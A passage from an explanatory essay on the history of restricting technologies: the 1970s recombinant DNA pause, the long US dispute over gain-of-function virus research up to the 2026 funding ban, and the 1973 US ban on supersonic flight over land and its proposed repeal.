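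In 1976, Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, read about the dispute in a local newspaper and called public hearings. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The city council then ordered a halt. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, says it stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months, while Talbot says it stopped only P3 and P4 research, for six months.

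The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a community worker and a former mayor. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

Other towns followed, and by 2024 about ninety communities around Boston had their own rules. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the biotechnology industry, because companies and their investors knew what a town would allow. The rules also kept local officials involved long after the federal debate had died down. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen, a Cambridge company, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company's president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered the city's questions.

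### Why the rules loosened

Specialists in infectious disease had played little part in the early debate. In June 1977, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. That year biologists also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria cannot remove them, so *E. coli* was unlikely to make a working human protein from a random piece of human DNA.

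NIH scientists also tested a version of the feared experiment. Working in a P4 laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into crippled *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none became infected with the virus. The results, published in 1979, suggested that moving a tumor virus into bacteria made it far less dangerous, but they did not prove that every such combination was safe.

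The NIH issued its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978. It lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also set up a procedure for further changes, and for several years the agency amended the guidelines about every three months, usually to relax them. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

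### Patents and insulin

Commercial interest in recombinant DNA predated the Asilomar conference. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read a May 1974 *New York Times* article about how bacteria might one day make insulin. That November, the university applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Both men had signed the letter calling for restraint. Berg found out about the application shortly before the conference and was furious, but few of the other participants knew. Cobb believes that if a journalist had reported the application, the meeting would have looked like a scheme to get rich and would have collapsed.

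Cohen later argued that the patent would improve safety, because Stanford could require companies to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi sees little evidence that it did. In early 1977, UCSF researchers racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the resulting bacteria for a month after discovering the mistake, and eventually destroyed them. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

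Boyer had co-founded Genentech in April 1976. The strictest rules applied to DNA taken from animals and viruses, so he had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch to avoid working in a P4 laboratory. Genentech's bacteria produced human insulin in September 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients four years later. The guidelines did not stop anyone from making insulin, but Yi thinks they may have determined who made it first.

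Companies wanted looser rules, and so did most of the scientists advising the NIH. Yi plausibly argues that commercial pressure helped loosen the rules. But the evidence from Falmouth and the mouse experiments also supported loosening them, and no accident in the following decades contradicted that evidence.

### Did scientists keep the question to themselves?

Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, said at the time that Asilomar was like asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. The organizers had briefly considered inviting one of the group's allies, the MIT biologist Ethan Signer. He wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they left him out. Critics have since made the same complaint, arguing that scientists made themselves the natural people to settle the issue by treating it as one of laboratory safety.

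Berg replied decades later that the agenda was deliberately narrow, because the participants had only three and a half days and it was "premature" to debate speculative, distant uses. He was right that editing human embryos was far off, since nobody attempted it for another 40 years. His defense is weaker for weapons, because the Soviet program was already under way. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. Meselson could have explained the threat, though he could hardly have exposed the secret Soviet program.

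The Cambridge review board is the best evidence on whether self-interest distorted the scientists' judgment about safety. Its members had no grants to lose, and they insisted that the decision should not belong to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment," but they approved much the same rules as the scientists had. They also decided that the wider ethical questions lay outside their task, so their review did not help the critics on those questions.

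### Was the pause needless?

Watson soon said that he had been a "jackass" to sign the 1974 letter. Boyer came to think that everyone had "overreacted somewhat," and Cohen said that their concerns had come "out of thin air." The safety record supports their view. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. Containment might explain the clean record in the first few years, but it can hardly explain the record after the NIH had relaxed so many of its rules.

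Capron answers that the scientists could not have known this in 1974. He compares them to people who wiped down their groceries at the start of a pandemic, before anyone understood how the disease spread. Some biologists now use the same reasoning to oppose building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, although no one can make them yet.

Ignorance of the risks justifies caution, but a pause in research does not necessarily reduce that ignorance. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, on the "concentric circles of ignorance" that trapped the participants. Measuring the danger required experiments that might be dangerous. The moratorium produced almost no new evidence about risk, and the mouse results appeared four years after it ended. But it gave scientists time to design containment, which then let them do the risky experiments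 and measure the danger.

Gaining that time delayed little research, since the moratorium lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment. The guidelines held back research more, because they made some useful work slow or impossible for years. Berg still thought the caution was worthwhile because he believed it had eased public fears and helped the technology succeed. He also counted better laboratory safety among Asilomar's most important results. Better safety was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous, since a virus had infected his entire staff.

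## Restricted after the result was in hand: gain-of-function research

The dispute over gain-of-function research began after two teams had already done the contested experiments and written them up, whereas biologists paused recombinant DNA research before anyone had done the experiment they feared most. In 2011, scientists in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, spread through the air between ferrets. Officials could not undo the result, so they argued first about whether to publish it and later about whether to fund similar work. The United States did not prohibit federal funding of such research outright until July 2026, almost 15 years later.

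### What the term covers

In biology, a gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues of roughly 20,000 papers that use the term in their title or abstract. Only 15 of them described experiments that met the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research.

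Regulators worry about a much narrower class of research, which is expected to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more virulent (more harmful to those it infects). The virologist Michael Imperiale estimated in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do this work. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, the label "gain of function" first emerged in debates over policy, not from scientists. Federal officials have since redefined the category several times, and each version has caused problems.

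### Warnings without force

In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, so this was a precursor to making a human virus more dangerous. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by the US government's science advisers, the National Academies, called for experts to review seven kinds of experiments before anyone carried them out or published them. These included experiments that would make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or able to infect new species.

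The ferret studies plainly belonged on the list the committee had drawn up seven years earlier, but the list was not binding, and no official had to check grant proposals against it. The government followed the committee's advice to set up a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work that others could misuse. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. In the meantime, the NIH had paid for both ferret studies.

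### The ferret studies

Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced his result at a flu conference in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had a similar result. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds, but it did not spread between people. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for humans.

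The experiments fully demonstrated that researchers could alter a dangerous virus to spread more easily between mammals, which is the capability regulators now restrict. They did not show that either virus could cause a human pandemic, which nobody could ethically test. Fouchier clarified in early 2012 that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it.

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011, the biosecurity board voted unanimously that the journals should publish neither paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It asked them to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. But the board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. There was also no precedent for withholding the results of an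 approved, publicly funded project after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

The board still wanted flu researchers and health officials to have the missing details, but no system existed for deciding who qualified in each country. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 doubted that anyone could create one quickly. They preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full.

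The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision, according to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Members still thought the papers could be misused, but new information had changed how they weighed the risks and benefits, CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. Imperiale, who sat on the board, found the public health argument for publication compelling but recalled wondering afterward, "what if something bad does happen?"

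The US health secretary accepted the recommendation on April 20. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his revised paper abroad, and it granted the license that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Flu researchers had meanwhile imposed a restriction on themselves. In January 2012, about 40 of them, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to pause for 60 days any research on making H5N1 more transmissible. They extended the pause and ended it in January 2013. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new rules for funding and overseeing such research in February 2013.

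Unlike the signatories of the 1974 letter, the flu researchers already had their results when they paused, so they deferred only further work. Their pause also applied to only one virus. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes a young butcher in Shanghai who fell ill with another bird flu, H7N9, in March 2013 and soon died. That August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues announced plans for gain-of-function experiments on H7N9, which the pause would not have covered even if it had still been in force.

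### What officials could still restrict

Once the ferret studies existed, a government or journal could still limit the spread of the details. But by December 2011 the editors, reviewers and board members had read the papers, and a conference audience had heard the main finding. Redaction could have withheld the method, at least for a time, but any competent team could still have learned that the experiment had worked and inferred that the same effort was likely to succeed. Both papers have been public since the summer of 2012, and no later American rule has restricted access to them.

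Officials can also refuse to fund more experiments. Refusing matters because the NIH has historically funded the riskiest American work, but a company or a foreign government can still pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. Federal policy generally does not regulate private research, except through rules on who may possess certain listed pathogens and toxins.

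Those rules give the government some control over whether the experiments are repeated, because a scientist who has read the papers still needs the virus, a secure laboratory and trained staff. Limiting repeat experiments lowers the chance of an accident, since fewer people handle dangerous viruses, but it does much less to prevent deliberate misuse. A government or group that wanted a weapon could work from the published papers and ignore American funding rules, although it would still need considerable skill. The board's first vote was mainly about misuse, but most American restrictions since then have been better suited to preventing accidents.

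### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014, dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1, workers found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. News then broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to argue that the best American laboratories did not make mistakes.

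About 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July to discuss laboratory safety. Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, had helped organize the meeting before the accidents became news. Some participants wanted a moratorium, while others thought that was too hostile to experiments. They agreed to call for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits, and hundreds of scientists signed the call. A rival group, Scientists for Science, collected hundreds of signatures for a statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

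On October 17, 2014, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

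The definition depended on a prediction, and officials were often cautious. Undark reported that the NIH held up several flu projects that it later judged to be low-risk. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, had to stop all his work on seasonal flu viruses, although he said he had not proposed to create a new one. Universities became cautious too. In 2017, safety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory to confiscate weakened bird flu viruses. She said the university later acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous.

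In another case, the same definition may have been too loose. During the pause, NIH continued to fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China through a nonprofit called EcoHealth Alliance. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible, and Peter Daszak, the head of EcoHealth, both testified that the experiments did not meet the definition. Critics disagree because some of the viruses made there later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The group campaigns on the issue, but the dispute is real because the rule was based on what officials expected, and people can disagree about how to apply it when the results turn out differently.

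### Is the research worth the risk?

Virologists who defend the experiments argue that flu viruses are evolving in nature anyway, and that health officials need to know which changes to watch for. Kawaoka said that his findings had already proved useful by showing that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine, but the United States had begun stockpiling H5N1 vaccine years before the ferret studies. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, argued more generally that nobody can predict which experiment will produce the next important result, which is true but applies equally to safer experiments.

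Lipsitch doubts that the findings predict much about natural outbreaks. He cites a mutation that crippled a common flu virus in the laboratory. Years later, a drug-resistant flu with the same mutation spread around the world because other changes in the virus had made the mutation advantageous. A result from one strain may mislead people monitoring another.

In 2014, Lipsitch and Alison Galvani published an estimate of the danger in *PLOS Medicine*. American high-containment laboratories had recorded about two staff infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory operation. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20 percent chance of at least one infection. Most such infections might not spread to anyone else, but one involving a virus designed to spread could start a pandemic.

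Some prominent virologists replied that Lipsitch and Galvani had misread the infection data. Fouchier argued that an average rate overstated the risk in a specialized flu laboratory with extra precautions. He may well be right, but even a lower rate could be too high when a single failure could kill millions. The two sides disagree mostly about the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak and the number of lives the research might save, and nobody has measured either well.

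Defenders of the research also object to the rules on practical grounds. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks policymakers are worrying about research that is far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab." If the rules discourage ordinary virology, the country could be less prepared for the next natural pandemic. The stopped flu projects are some evidence for this concern.

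### Review by a secret committee, then COVID-19

On December 19, 2017, the NIH lifted the funding pause, and the health department introduced a framework for reviewing proposals individually. A committee whose members the department did not name would review work expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen." This meant a pathogen that had been made more transmissible or virulent and was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness.

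The committee saw only the proposals that funding agencies chose to refer, so much depended on how the agencies interpreted the definition. An anonymous scientist told Undark that they applied for NIH money in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. The scientist argued that the proposal did not need special review because the laboratory virus was weaker than the strains already widespread in people. The NIH disagreed, and the committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

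By then, COVID-19 had changed the politics. Nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory accident in Wuhan. Zimmer and Gorman (2021) wrote that most coronavirus experts favored an animal origin, but the possibility of an accident still brought gain-of-function research to the attention of people who had never heard of the ferret studies. The damage a new virus could do was "no longer abstract," as Lipsitch put it in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Clearer guidance needed for risky pathogen experiments* (2022).

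Republicans introduced bills against the research in Congress and several states, and Florida passed one in 2023. In September 2024, a Senate committee approved the Risky Research Review Act with bipartisan support. The act would give an independent board the power to block federal funding, but Congress has not enacted it. The pandemic's origin remains a bitterly partisan question. On July 29, 2026, Fauci appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee and declined to answer dozens of questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

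### A policy that never took effect

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that came closer than any other to satisfying both camps. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, it dropped the phrase "gain of function" as too vague and referred instead to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential." More studies would need special review than before, but fewer than under an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and that scientists who feared rules would impede useful research were also largely optimistic.

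Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling his staff to revise or replace it within 120 days.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) revived the old term as "dangerous gain-of-function research." The term covered any work on an infectious agent or toxin that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, and "could result in significant societal consequences." The Congressional Research Service noted that the list of outcomes resembled those in earlier policies. Officials had previously used such lists to select research for review, but the order used its list to stop research and did not limit the list to particular pathogens.

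Two days later, the NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June it ordered an end to funding for such research in China, in other countries of concern, and wherever oversight was inadequate. It suspended the remaining funding for this research.

To decide which projects the order covered, staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute listed those that might qualify and removed the ones they thought did not. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered them to submit the full list for a pause. The NIH defended his decision in a statement, reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that accused the staff of having "inappropriately made an assessment."

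By July 2025 the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills many people, but experts don't usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. The order's 120-day deadline passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virus research.

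### Where American policy stands in late 2026

The replacement policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research (United States Government, 2026). An independent body must first review any other project that might produce one of the seven outcomes. Scientists who realize that their work may have gone beyond what the policy allows must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They and their universities can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

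The new body makes recommendations, but the funding agencies still decide. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, was therefore only partly right when he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the agencies would no longer judge their own work.

The definition is as uncertain as before. A project is "dangerous" if it has a substantial risk of producing one of the outcomes and could do serious harm to society. It is only "potentially" dangerous if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood." The policy bans the first category and allows funding for the second, but gives no probability that separates them. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the possible medical benefits, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the policy could turn out to be anything from too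 permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

The pause that began in 2025 is still in force. The NIH will lift it once the review body exists and the agencies have issued guidance, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy sets the deadline for guidance at 120 days in one place (mid-November 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027). In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no NIH guidance and described the flagged projects as paused.

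| Restriction | Date | What it limited | Lag from the ferret results (September 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies' list | 2004 | nothing | about −7 years |
| Biosecurity board's request | December 2011 | details in two papers, until it reversed itself | 3 months |
| Researchers' pause | January 2012 | H5N1 transmissibility research, for a year | 4 months |
| Federal funding pause | October 2014 | new money for some flu, SARS and MERS research | 3 years |
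| Review framework | December 2017 | federal money, case by case | over 6 years |
| Biden administration's policy | May 2024 | nothing, since it never took effect | over 12 years |
| Executive order | May 2025 | federal money, pending a new policy | over 13 years |
| Funding ban | July 2026 | federal money | almost 15 years |

Private research remains largely outside these rules. Universities that take federal money must report risky projects that others fund, but the government only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar safeguards. The policy states that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

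The policy does restrict one technology before its demonstration, by treating the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made, as dangerous gain-of-function research. No government had previously passed a law against such work, and some scientists think a ban is premature, according to a Chinese translation of Reardon's article on Huxiu. The American ban covers only federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could still try to make a mirror organism.

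## Restricted after people had lived with it: supersonic flight over land

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after Americans had been hearing sonic booms from military jets for nearly two decades. The government had subjected one city to eight booms a day for six months to see how its residents would react. The public therefore knew the harm well before the ban, although the ban came almost three years before any airline carried passengers faster than sound. In 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wrote the ban, proposed to repeal it because test flights had shown that an aircraft can exceed the speed of sound without a boom reaching the ground.

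### What people on the ground hear

An aircraft sends out pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound, or Mach 1. If it flies faster than that, it overtakes its own waves, and they pile up into shock waves. On the way down, these merge into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). People on the ground hear a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays above Mach 1, so a supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles could expose people along most of the route to the noise.

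Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, which is how much it raises the air pressure above normal, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,100 psf, so a boom of 1.5 psf raises it by less than a thousandth. The boom startles people because the pressure rises within a few thousandths of a second, and it can rattle a house.

### From test pilots to airline passengers

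On October 14, 1947, the Air Force pilot Chuck Yeager passed Mach 1 over the Mojave Desert in the Bell X-1, a small rocket plane dropped from a bomber. The flight was a proof of principle for supersonic travel, since the X-1 had room for only one pilot and fuel for only a few minutes.

Sonic booms from military aircraft were causing harm before supersonic airliners entered service. The Air Force put supersonic fighters into regular service in the mid-1950s, and by the late 1960s it had received tens of thousands of damage claims, mostly for broken glass and cracked plaster. Aerospace America traces the 1973 ban to complaints about these military booms.

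The full demonstration came in 1969. The Soviet Tu-144 had first flown on the last day of 1968, and the British and French Concorde followed in March. Both prototypes passed Mach 1 later that year. First use, meaning regular passenger service, began with Concorde in January 1976.

| Event | Date | Lag to the ban (March 1973) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeager's flight (proof of principle) | October 1947 | over 25 years |
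| Supersonic fighters in regular service (first widespread harm) | mid-1950s | about 18 years |
| Oklahoma City test begins | February 1964 | 9 years |
| Airliner prototype passes Mach 1 (full demonstration) | June 1969 | almost 4 years |
| Concorde passenger service (first use) | January 1976 | about −3 years |

### Six months of booms in Oklahoma City

In the early 1960s the American government was planning to help pay for a supersonic airliner, and officials wanted to know whether people would put up with its sonic booms. From February to July 1964, the FAA had aircraft fly over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed eight times a day, in the morning and early afternoon, to imitate an airline timetable. The flights produced 1,253 booms. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) describes how residents reacted. Borsky's team at the National Opinion Research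 Center interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times each. The interviewers presented the survey as a general one about living in the area, and gave people a chance to bring up the booms before asking about them directly.

The planners wanted booms of 1.5 pounds per square foot for most of the test and 2.0 toward the end. Weather and practical problems kept the averages lower.

| Period | Average boom under the flight path | More than a little annoyed | Felt like complaining | Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
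|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 psf | 37% | 16% | over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 psf | 44% | 23% | 81% |
| Last 7 weeks | 1.60 psf | 56% | 22% | 73% |

By the end, 27 percent of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms, but under 5 percent, or about one in twelve of those who were annoyed, had ever called the FAA's complaint office. Borsky did not take the low number of complaints as contentment, because 70 percent of residents did not know where to complain and only 14 percent thought they had a good chance of changing anything.

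Engineers put instruments in test houses and found no significant damage. More than 40 percent of residents still believed the booms had damaged their homes, as did 86 percent of those who complained.

### Two ways to read the figures

Borsky wrote that the "overwhelming majority" felt they could live with the booms, and he thought that opinion could become even more favorable. Among residents who believed that the airliner was essential to the country, that local booms were unavoidable and that booms did no damage, 92 percent could accept them at the end of the test. Among those who believed none of this, only 57 percent could. These beliefs may have made people more tolerant, in which case a good information campaign could win others over. But the booms may also have shaped the beliefs, since a person whom they woke or frightened had reason to decide that they were unnecessary and harmful.

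Opponents of the airliner cared more about the minority who found the booms intolerable. If airline routes exposed 50 million Americans to booms and they reacted as people in Oklahoma City had, that minority would number more than 13 million. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the best-known opposition group, the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, in 1967.

The test conditions had also been favorable. The aircraft never flew at night, and Borsky warned that night booms might annoy people more and make them more hostile to daytime ones. Almost a third of residents had a personal or family connection with aviation, and more than three quarters recognized how much the local economy depended on it. Borsky found that people with direct ties to the industry held much the same views as their neighbors, but he thought the city's general goodwill toward aviation had helped residents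 tolerate the booms.

The growth in annoyance was a worse sign for the airliner than the final figure. Borsky attributed it mainly to stronger booms and only partly to continued exposure. Yet between the first and second interviews the average boom grew by just 9 percent, while the share of people who could not accept the booms roughly doubled. Because the booms got stronger as the exposure went on, nobody could separate the two effects, but people may have been losing patience. The FAA now says that tests in the 1960s and 1970s caused a "significant public backlash," which led to the ban.

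### From a noise law to a ban

In July 1968, Congress gave the FAA power to control aircraft noise and sonic booms. States and cities could not act themselves, because only the federal government regulates aircraft in flight. In April 1970, the FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over land, about ten months after an airliner prototype first passed Mach 1.

Congress, meanwhile, was deciding whether to keep funding the American airliner, which Boeing was developing largely with public money. Opponents objected to the subsidy, the booms, the noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. The House of Representatives voted against further funding on March 18, 1971, and the Senate followed six days later, 51 to 46. Boeing had not finished a prototype, so Congress stopped the American aircraft before it could be demonstrated, though the Soviet and European ones had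 by then been flying for two years. Boeing was still free to continue with private money, but it did not.

The FAA published the final ban in the Federal Register on March 28, 1973, and it took effect on April 27. No civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over the United States or its territorial waters without special authorization. Military jets, which had caused nearly all of the booms, could still fly supersonic because the FAA's authority covered only civil aircraft.

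Once Concorde was in use, people on the coast began to hear its booms while it was still over the ocean, which the existing rule did not cover. Some of these were secondary booms, which travel up from the aircraft or bounce off the surface, bend in the upper atmosphere and come down much farther away. In 1978 the FAA therefore barred supersonic aircraft flying to or from American airports from causing a boom on American soil, even while they were outside the country.

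### Why the FAA limited speed

Some companies asked the FAA to set a maximum overpressure and let any aircraft that stayed below it fly supersonically over land, but officials replied that there was "no basis for establishing an 'acceptable' overpressure limit." None of the companies had offered evidence for a particular number, or even that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance. A limit would also have been hard to enforce, because pilots could read their speed on a Mach meter but had no way to tell how strong a boom was when it reached the ground.

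Another commenter wanted to allow any boom that did no damage. The FAA rejected this too, because it aimed to prevent disturbance, and a boom could disturb people badly without causing damage. In effect, officials had sided with the minority in Oklahoma City. They put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly, which the Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) identified as the policy behind the rule. For the same reason, they refused to let airlines use regular routes as experimental boom corridors.

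One commenter objected that no supersonic airliner would enter service for years and that there was no emergency. The FAA agreed that there was no emergency but saw this as a reason to act early. Officials did not want manufacturers to "make major technological decisions" assuming that the government would eventually permit regular booms over land. They wanted to restrict the technology before it had owners and customers in the United States. By that measure the ban was early, although the public had known about booms for years.

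The FAA also rejected calls for a ban with no exceptions, writing that giving up the technology was "not a rational substitute for its controlled growth." It allowed two exceptions. A company could apply to test a supersonic aircraft in a designated area if it could not do so safely or properly over the ocean. It could also fly outside those areas if it proved that no measurable boom would reach the ground under any foreseeable conditions. Nobody in 1973 could predict booms well enough to use the second exception, but it established in advance what kind of demonstration could end the ban.

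### Did noise or cost keep supersonic travel small?

Concorde was the only supersonic airliner to serve the United States, as the FAA noted in *Civil Supersonic Airplane Noise Type Certification Standards and Operating Rules*. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and it retired in 2003. The ban on supersonic flight over land closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which might have attracted more buyers.

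Cost was probably the greater obstacle. Concorde could legally fly at full speed over the Atlantic, the world's best market for expensive tickets, but only two airlines wanted it. It burned roughly as much fuel on a crossing as a Boeing 747, which carried about four times as many passengers. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, two months before the ban. They had known since 1970 that a ban was likely, so noise may have affected their decision, but rising fuel prices soon made Concorde even more expensive to fly.

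The Soviet Union provides a rough test of what might have happened without a ban. The Tu-144 carried passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, for about seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978. The aircraft was unreliable and used a lot of fuel, so its failure doesn't prove that a better one would have failed too, but it does show that permission to make sonic booms over land was not enough to keep a supersonic service running.

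The ban may have mattered more for aircraft that nobody built. A commenter on the 1970 proposal warned that investors would not finance small supersonic aircraft if a company had to design, build and test one before finding out whether it could legally fly. The FAA answered that companies should bear this risk and not pass it to the public. By mid-2026 the agency had issued only four special authorizations to exceed Mach 1, the first in 2003. The rule may have discouraged inventors during the 30 years before the first authorization, or few of them may have had an aircraft worth testing.

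### Flying faster than sound without a boom

The technique behind the proposed repeal relies on sound traveling faster in warm air than in cold. The air near the ground is usually warmer than the air at cruising altitude, so the lower part of a shock wave speeds up as it descends, and the wave bends upward. If the aircraft is flying only slightly faster than sound, the wave can turn back before it reaches the ground. Engineers call this Mach cutoff.

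NASA tested the technique by flying a supersonic aircraft under suitable conditions and measuring the sound on the ground. When it worked, the only sound from the aircraft was a low rumble about as loud as background street noise. NASA's researchers published these results in 2016, but the ban stayed in place. In early 2025 Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company that wants to build an airliner, repeated the test with its XB-1 test aircraft. On June 6, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. NASA's earlier demonstration had not changed the rule, which suggests that changing it also took a company with a commercial interest and a sympathetic government.

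The order gave the FAA until December 3, 2025, to publish a proposal, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The agency published it seven months late, on July 2, 2026. Under the proposal, an airline could exceed Mach 1 over land if the overpressure on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 psf, a tenth of the average boom in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City test. Once the airline had shown the FAA that it could meet this limit, it would no longer need permission for each aircraft and test area.

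The public had until August 17 to comment. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in March that would require the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version on July 22. As of August 2026, neither the proposal nor the bill had taken effect, so the 1973 ban still applied.

Even a final rule would not allow flight over land at Concorde's cruising speed of about Mach 2, because Mach cutoff works only slightly above Mach 1. Airlines would also have to wait for rules on takeoff and landing noise, and the FAA does not expect a manufacturer to seek approval for a new airliner based on this proposal alone. The order requires final noise standards by June 2027.

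### What the new tests changed

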